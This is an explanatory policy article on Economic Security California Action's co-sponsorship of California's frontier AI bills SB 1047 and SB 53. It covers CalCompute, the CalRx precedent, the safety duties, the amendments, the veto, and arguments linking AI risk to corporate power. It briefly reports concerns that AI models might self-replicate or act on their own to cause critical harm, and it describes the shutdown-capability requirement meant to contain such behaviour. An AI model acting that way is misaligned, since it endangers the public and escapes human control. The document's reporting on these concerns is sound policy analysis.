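# Economic-justice groups as co-sponsors of California's frontier AI bills

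## The groups behind the bills and what co-sponsorship means

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) is an advocacy group that campaigns for guaranteed income, tax credits for low-income families and stronger limits on monopolies. It co-sponsored two California bills on the most advanced AI systems. Its partners were organizations mainly worried that such systems could cause mass casualties or very large damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. Both bills combined safety rules for AI developers with a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

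### Authors, sponsors and the path of a bill

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the person or group who "develops a measure and advocates its passage". *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that in Congress, the sponsor is instead the legislator whose name is on the bill. Organizations that sponsor a California bill together are co-sponsors. Legislative staff sometimes write "source" for sponsor and "co-source" for co-sponsor.

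Outside groups routinely sponsor bills in California. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), a study of California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014, found that outside groups sponsored 40% of the bills introduced and over 60% of those that became law. Groups may also prefer bills that already stand a good chance, so the gap does not prove that sponsorship gets bills passed. *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*, by the public broadcaster KQED, found that 116 legislators, all but four, carried at least one sponsored bill in 2013–2014. The true number is probably higher, because naming a sponsor is optional and staff and lobbyists told KQED that legislators often refuse to do it.

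The sponsors of Wiener's SB 1047 were open about their role. Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) named itself as a co-sponsor in the first sentence of its press release on the bill, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024). Co-sponsorship does not show which organization wrote which clause.

Sponsors' public work is easier to follow. They write to committees, attend hearings and lobby the governor. The three co-sponsors of SB 53 and their allies wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that broad non-disclosure agreements keep AI workers from reporting dangers. On 8 April 2025 ESCAA's director, Teri Olle, was in Sacramento to testify for a bill against algorithmic price fixing, and Economic Security California Action (2025) expected SB 53 to clear its own committee on a consent vote the same day. In a statement published by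 Senator Scott Wiener's office, Olle also urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047.

A bill has three readings in each house of the Legislature. The first reading introduces the bill, which then goes to one or more policy committees. Committee staff write an analysis that explains the bill and often names the main groups for and against it. A bill that would cost a state agency money must also clear the appropriations committee in each house, as both of Wiener's bills had to. The second reading follows the committee stage, and the third comes just before the floor vote, in which the full house votes. An ordinary bill needs a majority, which is 21 of the 40 senators and 41 of the 80 Assembly members. If the second house has amended the bill, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes it. The California State Senate's rules require two thirds of each house to override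 a veto, which means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members.

SB 53 shows the sequence. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it passed two Senate policy committees 13 to 0 in March and April 2025, the Appropriations Committee 6 to 0 in May, and the Senate floor 37 to 0 five days later. The Assembly amended it heavily and passed it 45 to 7 in September, so the Senate had to agree to the changes before the bill could reach Newsom. Wide support in the Legislature does not guarantee a signature. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after it had cleared the Senate 32 to 1.

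A signed bill provides money only if the Legislature makes an appropriation, a grant of funds for a stated purpose. The CalCompute section of SB 53 takes effect only if the Legislature does so.

### Economic Security California Action

ESCAA is the California affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a national organization that makes grants, runs issue campaigns and supports research on economic policy. Olle directed ESCAA through the campaigns for both bills and later became its vice president of states strategy. Her background was in issue advocacy rather than technology. *Teri Olle*, a short professional profile on The Org, describes her as an attorney who went on to campaign against toxic chemicals, pesticides and hunger, and for more women in politics.

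The group's best-known cause is guaranteed income, which gives people regular cash payments to spend as they choose. Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) says in *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* that it partnered with Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, on the first mayor-led test of the idea in the United States. It says the idea has since grown to 130 pilots with 40,000 recipients, including more than 30 pilots and 10,000 recipients in California. The group's figures appear to include the national organization's work.

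Pilots end when their funding runs out, and ESCAA describes its task as turning them into lasting policy. It has worked mainly through the tax system. The California Earned Income Tax Credit pays low-wage workers through their tax returns, and the Young Child Tax Credit adds to it for families with small children. ESCAA counts the tripling of these credits in 2019 among its achievements, though many others contribute to a legislative change of that size. It has also pressed for simpler filing, because families who never claim a credit don't benefit from it. In Los Angeles County, it works with officials on a pilot that finds eligible residents and refers them to free tax-preparation services.

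The second half of the program concerns prices and the companies that set them. ESCAA blames concentrated corporate power for the cost of groceries, care and prescription drugs, so it sees cash support and competition policy as serving the same households. It helped build the California Antimonopoly Table, a network of organizations that work on corporate concentration in the state. Other documents show some of the groups ESCAA works with, though none lists the Table's members. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Advocates Urge California Law Revision Commission to Back Strong Merger-Reform Framework* names ESCAA as a signatory to the advocates' request. Other signatories included the California Nurses Association, the Writers Guild of America West, the grocery workers' union and TechEquity Collaborative, a group concerned with the economic effects of technology. Olle also reviewed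 *Updating California's Antitrust Law*, a report by ESCAA's sister organization, Economic Security Project, with contributors from several of the same groups.

ESCAA therefore had allies in organized labor and a settled view of large technology companies when it began working on AI. A later section covers its argument linking catastrophic risk to corporate power. The remedy it proposed for AI, a public computing service, had a California precedent in medicine.

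### CalRx as a model of a public option

A public option is a good or service that government offers alongside private sellers. It gives customers another choice, and the added competition may lower prices. ESCAA cites CalRx, the state's generic-drug program, as the leading example of what California can do with a public option.

CalRx began with Newsom's first executive order, in January 2019, and the Legislature wrote it into law the next year. The statute lets the state develop, produce and distribute generic drugs and sell them at low cost. A progress report by CalRx (2023) traces the program to a proposal for more generic manufacturing in "highly concentrated, low competition drug markets". The state started with insulin because it judged that the market had failed to supply a cheap version.

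California committed $50 million to a partnership with Civica, a nonprofit drugmaker, rather than building its own factory. Civica is to develop equivalents of the three most widely used insulins, which a fact sheet from CalRx (2025) names as glargine, aspart and lispro. The drugs carry the state's label, and their price is supposed to track the cost of supply. The journalist Harold Meyerson called the program a public option in the manufacture and distribution of medicines. He reported a planned price of $30 for a ten-milliliter vial, when private companies generally charged about ten times as much. The state has since added naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, and a project to supply schools with the asthma drug albuterol.

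CalCompute clearly resembles CalRx. In each case a few companies control something that many people need, and the state arranges a second source of supply without taking over the first. Olle used the same language in July 2025, when she said in a release from Encode AI (2025) that SB 53 would create "a public option for cloud computing". There is less evidence that CalRx directly influenced CalCompute. CalRx was five years old when Wiener introduced SB 1047, but ESCAA does not say when it began supporting the program, and a shared phrase does not prove that anyone drafted CalCompute with insulin in mind. CalRx is best understood as the example that made such a proposal familiar in Sacramento.

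CalRx is also a cautionary precedent on timing and results. The first CalRx insulin, a glargine pen, was due on sale on 1 January 2026, according to Big Molecule Watch's *California's Governor Newsom Announces That State-Sponsored Insulin Pen Will Be Available* (2025). That is almost seven years after the executive order. KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* found that pharmacies around the state could get the drug but uptake had been limited. CalRx therefore shows that California can create a public option and bring a product to market, but not yet that the product changes how the market behaves.

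### Compute, frontier models and catastrophic risk

CalCompute would supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from large amounts of data. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points.

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so both bills relied mainly on the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). SB 1047 also placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. The smallest cluster it covered could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, and would need about eleven and a half days of continuous running at that speed to reach the training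 threshold.

The compute used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. It added that a model of that size might one day be able to cause grave harm, and that models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless. The committee's version of SB 1047 therefore let a state body adjust the threshold from 2027. It also applied only to training runs costing more than $100 million, which excluded small companies.

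Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI model helps to cause mass deaths or enormous damage. Each bill defined this risk differently. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which in the June 2024 version covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be a serious or violent felony if done by a human. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, SB 53 set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

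Higher prices, lost jobs and the market power of large companies do not meet these definitions on their own. The safety provisions of the bills ESCAA co-sponsored therefore mostly did not cover the harms it had spent years campaigning against. CalCompute was the part of the bills that addressed those harms most directly.

### The safety groups

The other co-sponsors came to the bills out of concern about catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, KQED reported. The Center is known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Action Fund made a more modest case for SB 1047. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, told KQED that people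 didn't have to find a machine uprising plausible to support the bill, because AI could also help hackers bring down infrastructure or help people design biological weapons.

Encode, whose founder and president is Sneha Revanur, co-sponsored both bills. It appears in the legislative papers under its earlier name, Encode Justice, and sometimes calls itself Encode AI. In 2025 it also organized five open letters against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. Encode says the letters represented more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. By that summer Calvin, who had argued for SB 1047 while at another organization, had joined Encode as general counsel and vice president of state affairs and was working on the bill's successor.

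The Secure AI Project joined as a co-sponsor for SB 53. Thomas Woodside, its co-founder and senior policy advisor, presented the bill as a way for the public to see how AI developers keep their systems secure. The group also led a coalition letter, in which it defended SB 53 point by point as an application of the expert report Newsom had commissioned after his veto. Bill analyses name sponsors but not their donors, and give no funding figures for any of these organizations.

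Many other groups backed SB 53 without co-sponsoring it. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded TechEquity Action, whose concerns come closest to ESCAA's, as a supporter. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the state council of the service employees' union also supported the bill. ESCAA was the only economic-justice group to co-sponsor either bill. The table follows two California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analyses, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* from April 2024 and *SB 53 (Wiener)* from April 2025, and later analyses from both houses agree with them.

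| Organization | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| Encode (formerly Encode Justice) | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsor | Not a co-sponsor |
| Secure AI Project | Not a co-sponsor | Co-sponsor |

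## SB 1047: safety duties and public computing in one bill

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, five months after he outlined his aims for AI legislation in a preliminary bill, SB 294. Besides the safety rules and CalCompute, SB 1047 included a duty to charge fair prices. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions, five from each house. Over those drafts, legislators revised but kept the safety duties, removed the pricing duty, and moved CalCompute from the state's technology department toward the University of California.

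### How the partners came together

Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047 from the start. Its launch release doesn't explain how the organization joined the safety groups or who wrote the CalCompute clause, and neither do the main committee analyses.

The co-sponsors' letters to legislators show more clearly what each group wanted. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted all three in their April 2024 analysis. The Center for AI Safety wrote about the risk of extinction and cited a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that developers could no longer assume the next systems would be unable to replicate themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Encode listed the safeguards in the bill, such as testing before release and protection against hackers. ESCAA wrote about market concentration and defended the pricing duty.

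In these excerpts, each partner argued for the provisions closest to its own work, but this does not show who drafted those provisions. Committee staff chose the excerpts, and Wiener defended both the safety rules and the economic provisions in his own statements.

Few other economic-justice groups supported the bill at this stage, and ESCAA seems to have entered the alliance without its usual partners. Besides the three co-sponsors, the April analysis lists 38 supporters, most of them AI safety groups, startups and investors. The only labor organization among them is a district council of the Iron Workers. The list does not include the nurses', screenwriters' and grocery workers' unions that have worked with ESCAA on antitrust law. TechEquity is also absent, although committee staff quoted its principles for AI policy, which include a call to address concentrated power.

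### What the bill required of AI developers

The safety rules applied to "covered models". The introduced text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Judiciary Committee staff objected that the bill did not make clear who would choose the benchmarks. By June, the $100 million cost condition had replaced the performance test.

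Wiener defended the compute threshold by arguing that the largest existing models were not yet dangerous but showed warning signs in safety tests, so developers of much larger models should test for dangerous abilities before release. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting requirements.

The February bill based its duties on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer that could rule this out certified so under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties. Other developers had to put safeguards in place before training and test the model afterwards.

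The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this exemption in June 2024. Its staff found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist. They also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated every model above the threshold as risky.

The final text appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

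- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- build the capability to shut it down promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, including a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- publish the protocol, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety.

The bill required the developer to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

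For as long as the model was in use, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance each year, and the developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about the customer's plans and keep records for seven years.

The bill's audit requirements became stricter as it advanced. The February text called for third-party audits only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, asked legislators to strengthen this requirement, arguing that developers should not judge their own safety work. The June version required a certificate from an accredited auditor starting in 2028, and the final version required annual independent audits starting in 2026.

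Amendments narrowed the bill's penalties. The February version let the Attorney General seek up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The final text kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of the computing power used in training. It also limited these penalties to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that had just reached the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

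The whistleblower section at first protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the safety rules. The final version also protected reports to the Labor Commissioner and covered contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks. It protected warnings about dangerous models even when the employer had broken no law. It also required developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

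### The pricing duty

ESCAA announced at the launch that the bill would require "fair and transparent pricing". Section 22605 of the introduced text required operators of large computing clusters, and developers that sold access to covered models, to publish a uniform price schedule for a given quality and quantity of service. A company could apparently offer a lower unit price on large orders, but customers who bought the same amount of the same service would pay the same price. The section also banned "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or access.

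ESCAA explained the purpose of the pricing rules in its letter to the Judiciary Committee. Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive resources in AI. They also owned businesses at other stages of the supply chain, so they could give some competitors better terms than others. A startup might, for example, pay more for computing power than a rival in which its supplier had invested. A public price list would expose the difference, and the uniform-price rule would forbid it. Wiener similarly said that smaller startups should have the same opportunities as larger companies. In his announcement of the bill, published by the California Senate, he also promised transparent pricing.

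CalCompute and the pricing duty were the parts of SB 1047 closest to ordinary anti-monopoly policy. CalCompute would have added a public supplier to the computing market, and the pricing duty would have regulated the existing private suppliers.

The drafting was weak in places. The bill did not define "noncompetitive activity," and its ban on discrimination that was already unlawful added little. The Attorney General could enforce the whole chapter, including the pricing section, but the remedies were better suited to safety violations. A court could grant an injunction only for harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The main penalty was a share of the cost of developing a covered model, which would be hard to calculate for a cloud company that had not developed one.

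By the Judiciary hearing in April, the bill had gained an exception that let cluster operators give free, discounted or preferential access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers. Without it, a rule meant to help smaller users could have stopped cloud companies from donating computing power to universities.

The pricing duty was still in the bill when the Assembly privacy committee considered it on 18 June. The final text omits the duty and skips from section 22604 to section 22606. Legislators therefore removed it in one of the last four sets of amendments, dated 20 June to 22 August.

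The final bill also dropped a smaller economic provision. The February version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers and monitor both the market for AI models and their safety risks. The final version removed the office and did not assign market monitoring to any other body.

ESCAA did not mention pricing in its May, June and August statements on the bill, although the pricing duty was still in the bill in May. The group may have accepted losing it to keep the bill alive, or it may always have cared more about CalCompute.

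### CalCompute from draft to draft

Under the February bill, the California Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster focused on research into the safe use of large AI models and on "equitable innovation". It would have included a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, with staff to run it and help its users. The consultants would have had to study the dominant cloud providers and their prices, and propose a process for deciding which projects would get access.

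Judiciary Committee staff supported the idea of a state computing cluster, CalCompute, with figures from the *Washington Post*. Meta planned to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips used for AI, while Stanford's language-processing research group had 68. In 2022, companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities produced three. The figures show a large gap between industry and academia, but not how much of it CalCompute could close, since the bill set no size or budget for the cluster.

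The bill allowed the state to accept private donations for CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned that most donations were likely to come from the large companies the bill would regulate. It recommended limiting donors' influence and giving preference to public funds. Committee staff also suggested stronger transparency rules to keep the industry from taking over the project.

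In June Wiener promised the Assembly privacy committee that he would place CalCompute in the state's university system. The campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* confirmed the move to the University of California, but the final text required only "reasonable efforts" to put it there "to the extent possible". The university could accept private donations for the cluster.

The final text also replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium under the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). Its members would come from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations and public-interest groups, among others. This gave workers and consumer advocates a say that the February bill had not guaranteed. The consortium's immediate task was to send the Legislature a framework for CalCompute by 1 January 2026, with cost estimates and possible funding sources, rather than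 create the cluster itself.

SB 1047 would not itself have funded CalCompute, because in both the first and last versions the CalCompute section would have taken effect only if a budget act provided money for it. The table compares three stages of the bill.

| Provision | Introduced text, February 2024 | Assembly committee version, June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same, with a separate $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
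| Exemption for models judged safe before training | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Required from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board in GovOps, no division |
| Public price schedule | Required | Required, with an exception for public and academic users | Absent |
| Planning of CalCompute | Consultants to the Department of Technology | Same, with a promise to move it to a university | Consortium in GovOps, with the University of California as preferred home |

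### The industry's case against the bill

SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed the result the next day and said that CalCompute would help researchers and startups "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest". But nine business associations had opposed the bill in April, and their campaign grew as the bill moved to the Assembly.

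A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill regulated the wrong models, because any compute threshold would be out of date within a year and small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Wiener replied that average performance rises predictably with computing power, so size was a reasonable signal of when to start testing. The Assembly committee's adjustable threshold partly addressed the concern about becoming outdated, but the state still could not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train.

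The coalition also said the bill required developers to show that a model was safe before training it, but they could not know this without training it. Judiciary Committee staff considered this a misreading because a developer only had to decide whether it could make such a finding, and could go ahead with safeguards if it could not. The June amendments ended this argument by removing the exemption.

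The Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, questioned whether the danger was real and said the bill would force developers to deal in "speculative fiction" about machines out of control. Committee staff answered that the heads of leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, also backed the bill. Their support showed that the concern was widely shared among experts, but not how likely a catastrophe was.

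The Chamber of Progress also challenged ESCAA's central argument, saying that the bill would strengthen the largest AI companies. Models derived from an existing model had lighter duties than models trained from scratch, so the group said it would be easier to build on an incumbent's product than to compete with it. Wiener replied that the vast majority of startups would have no duties, because only a handful of developers spent enough to face any. His answer was convincing for small companies but less so for a well-funded newcomer training its first frontier model, which would have had the same fixed compliance costs as Google or OpenAI and less revenue to pay for them.

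Even so, the Chamber of Progress, an industry opponent of the bill, praised the inclusion of CalCompute, the public computing cluster that ESCAA also supported.

ESCAA took a harder line in public. In a 28 June statement from Economic Security Project Action (2024), Olle said large technology companies were using "their monopoly power and massive budgets" to influence legislators. She compared AI with social media, where she said the industry had failed to regulate itself. She addressed the companies' motives and lobbying power, but left Wiener and committee staff to answer the technical objections. She also said little in response to opponents who did not work for large companies.

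### Open-source developers

Many of those opponents were open-source developers, who release AI models for anyone to download and modify. Their first concern was the shutdown requirement. A developer cannot turn off a model once it is on other people's computers, so a duty to do so would in effect have prohibited open release.

The sponsors' side responded with several changes that largely gave the opponents what they had asked for on this point. The June version limited the duty on modified copies to those the developer still controlled, and the final version applied the same limit to the original model. Assembly staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its own hardware, so downloaded models would not contain a "kill switch".

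Responsibility for modified models was harder to resolve. Fine-tuning is a smaller amount of further training that changes how a trained model behaves. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuned copies until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, almost a third of the main computing threshold. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the person who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee every misuse.

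Assembly committee staff conceded that fine-tuning posed a problem, because they doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all the possible retraining. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behavior with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. Leaked figures, which staff treated with caution, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or about 65 million times as many.

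The August amendments also addressed the worry that small developers would become liable by adapting someone else's model. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer, and no agency could change that limit. The amendments made clear, too, that people who fine-tuned an open model would not have to count the computing power others had used on it.

These changes did more to protect people who used open models than companies that released them. A company such as Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that copies modified by others did not cause critical harm. Supporters thought this was fair to ask of a company that could spend $100 million on training. Critics feared it would lead developers to stop releasing their most capable models.

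### Democrats in Congress and academic critics

Nine California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Pelosi called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored visible risks such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Her objection was awkward for ESCAA, given the group's own campaigns.

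Wiener had already conceded to the Judiciary Committee in the spring that the bill would not address all of AI's harms, but he called it a necessary step. He also argued that California had to act because joint action by the White House and Congress looked doubtful. Business groups instead wanted the state to wait for federal standards and warned that different rules in different states would confuse developers.

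Some of the researchers CalCompute was meant to help opposed the bill. Academics could evidently want public computing power and still reject the safety rules that came with it. Researchers at the University of California, the cluster's intended home, signed an open letter against the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a leading Stanford computer scientist, also opposed it. In April, Judiciary Committee staff had quoted her on how far the public sector lagged behind industry in resources and talent, as part of the case for CalCompute.

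### The August amendments, the final votes and the veto

Wiener announced the last major changes on 15 August, after taking advice from the industry. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the bill had cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee with significant amendments and had to pass by the end of the month.

Besides the changes to fine-tuning and CalCompute, the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. Earlier versions required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended bill instead required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law. This is easier to meet because it depends on whether a company behaved sensibly, not on a promise about the result.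 Critics still considered the burden excessive, while supporters answered that AI developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under existing law.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August. Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) described CalCompute that day as "a public option for AI development". Olle urged Newsom to sign the bill so that a few executives and investors would not decide for everyone else what was safe.

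The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by a vote of 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Opposition had risen from one vote to nine since May, even though the amendments had removed some of the provisions that the industry disliked most.

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. By then it had support well beyond AI safety organizations. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to him in favor, more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement, and the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board endorsed the bill. OpenAI opposed it, but Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it.

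Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, one day before his deadline. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The Chamber of Commerce had raised a similar objection in April. Newsom agreed that the state needed safety rules for AI and said he would work with experts, including Li, to develop them. Their work later helped shape SB 53.

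Newsom's veto message objected only to the safety rules and did not discuss CalCompute. A California governor can strike individual items from a bill only when they grant money. SB 1047 granted none, so he had to accept or reject it as a whole. By placing CalCompute in the same bill, ESCAA had exposed it to a dispute over unrelated safety rules. A separate bill might have avoided that dispute, though it would still have needed funding and might have attracted less attention.

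The Legislature did not override the veto. An override required 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The final bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly.

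## The argument that ties catastrophic risk to corporate power

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) blamed the technology industry for the veto of SB 1047. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024), Olle said the veto showed the power of companies that wanted to keep "a hands-off regulatory environment" and their profit margins. Her explanation was part of a wider argument that connects the safety rules to the public computing cluster. ESCAA made that argument in short press statements in 2024 and 2025, none of which contains all of it.

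### ESCAA's case in eight steps

The steps marked "stated" come from ESCAA. Those marked "implied" do not appear in its statements, but the argument has a gap without them.

1. Advanced AI takes so much computing power and money that a few companies control it. *Stated.* When Wiener introduced SB 1047, Economic Security California Action said that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the market and that the cost shut out people with good ideas.
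2. Those companies put profit before the public interest. *Stated.* Olle said so in June 2024 in a release from Economic Security Project Action.
3. The models they build could cause catastrophic harm. *Stated without evidence.* After the veto, ESCAA referred to a risk of "extreme harm", but it left the case for that risk to the safety groups.
4. A company that puts profit first will take too little care, because other people would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe. *Implied.*
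5. The companies use their money and market power to avoid regulation. *Stated.* Olle made this claim in June 2024 and again after the veto.
6. The public therefore needs binding safety rules. *Stated.* Olle complained after the veto that the public still had to hope for self-regulation and voluntary commitments.
7. Rules alone would leave the same companies deciding what AI is for. *Implied.*
8. The public therefore also needs computing power of its own. *Stated.* In NationofChange's *California Assembly introduces law to advance safety of artificial intelligence* (2025), Olle said that using AI for the public good required broader access to computing power.

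Olle came closest to connecting these steps when the Assembly passed SB 53. She said in Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) that when a few giants control a market, "innovation and public safety are at risk", but she did not explain how concentration makes AI less safe.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, offers a simpler explanation of why the two halves ended up together. It credits Economic Security Project Action with the idea of CalCompute and guesses that someone made a deal to combine that group's wish list with the safety groups' own. The guess fits the committee letters, in which each co-sponsor defended the provisions closest to its own work. It is also compatible with ESCAA's argument, since a group that makes a deal can still believe in both halves of it.

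### Who controls the computing power

Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, made the first step of the argument most fully in a 2025 guest commentary for CalMatters, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. She compared computing power to a highway system, and said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated it and that smaller companies could not build advanced models without access to it.

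Recent figures mostly support her. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the three companies' share of business spending on cloud infrastructure at 63% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. Total quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $107 billion over the same period. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), which uses Synergy's data, puts their share at 67%. These figures cover all cloud services, so they measure control over AI only indirectly.

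Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates from chip counts that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gave slightly lower figures, about two thirds and about 60%. The data does not cover every owner, but both sets of figures show a rising share. "A handful" of companies is therefore accurate, but "three" leaves out Meta and Oracle.

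A bigger difficulty is that owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rely almost entirely on these five companies for computing power, according to Epoch AI. Google both trains frontier models and rents chips to others. ESCAA's phrase "Big Tech" covers both chip owners and model developers, although CalCompute was meant to reduce the owners' control over computing power and the safety rules applied to the developers. The two groups may also become more alike. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both want to invest in their own computing power.

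DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also challenged the first step in early 2025 by matching or beating leading American models with far fewer resources. If others can do the same, computing costs keep out fewer competitors than ESCAA supposes. But the five largest owners of chips still increased their share of the world's total that year, despite cheaper training.

### Anti-monopoly scholarship on AI

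In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) provide much of the economic reasoning that ESCAA's statements leave out. They divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on an OpenAI model. The model runs on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

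The lower layers are the most concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the equipment needed to make the smallest chips. In a later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman described the model layer as more competitive than the cloud, though he called even its newer companies "well-resourced juggernauts".

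Concentration in a lower layer matters because a supplier there can use its market power against customers in the layers above. Besides the unequal pricing that ESCAA described to the Judiciary Committee, a cloud company can copy a customer's product or make it expensive to move data to another provider. Investors who expect this may not fund a customer that competes with its cloud provider.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that antitrust lawsuits can solve the problem. Cases take years and deal with one company at a time, and the Supreme Court has made several kinds of claim hard to win. In one case they cite, internet providers accused AT&T of selling them wholesale lines at high prices while charging its own retail customers low ones. The Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell to its rivals wholesale, so it did not have to treat them fairly. A developer squeezed this way by its cloud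 supplier could face the same obstacle.

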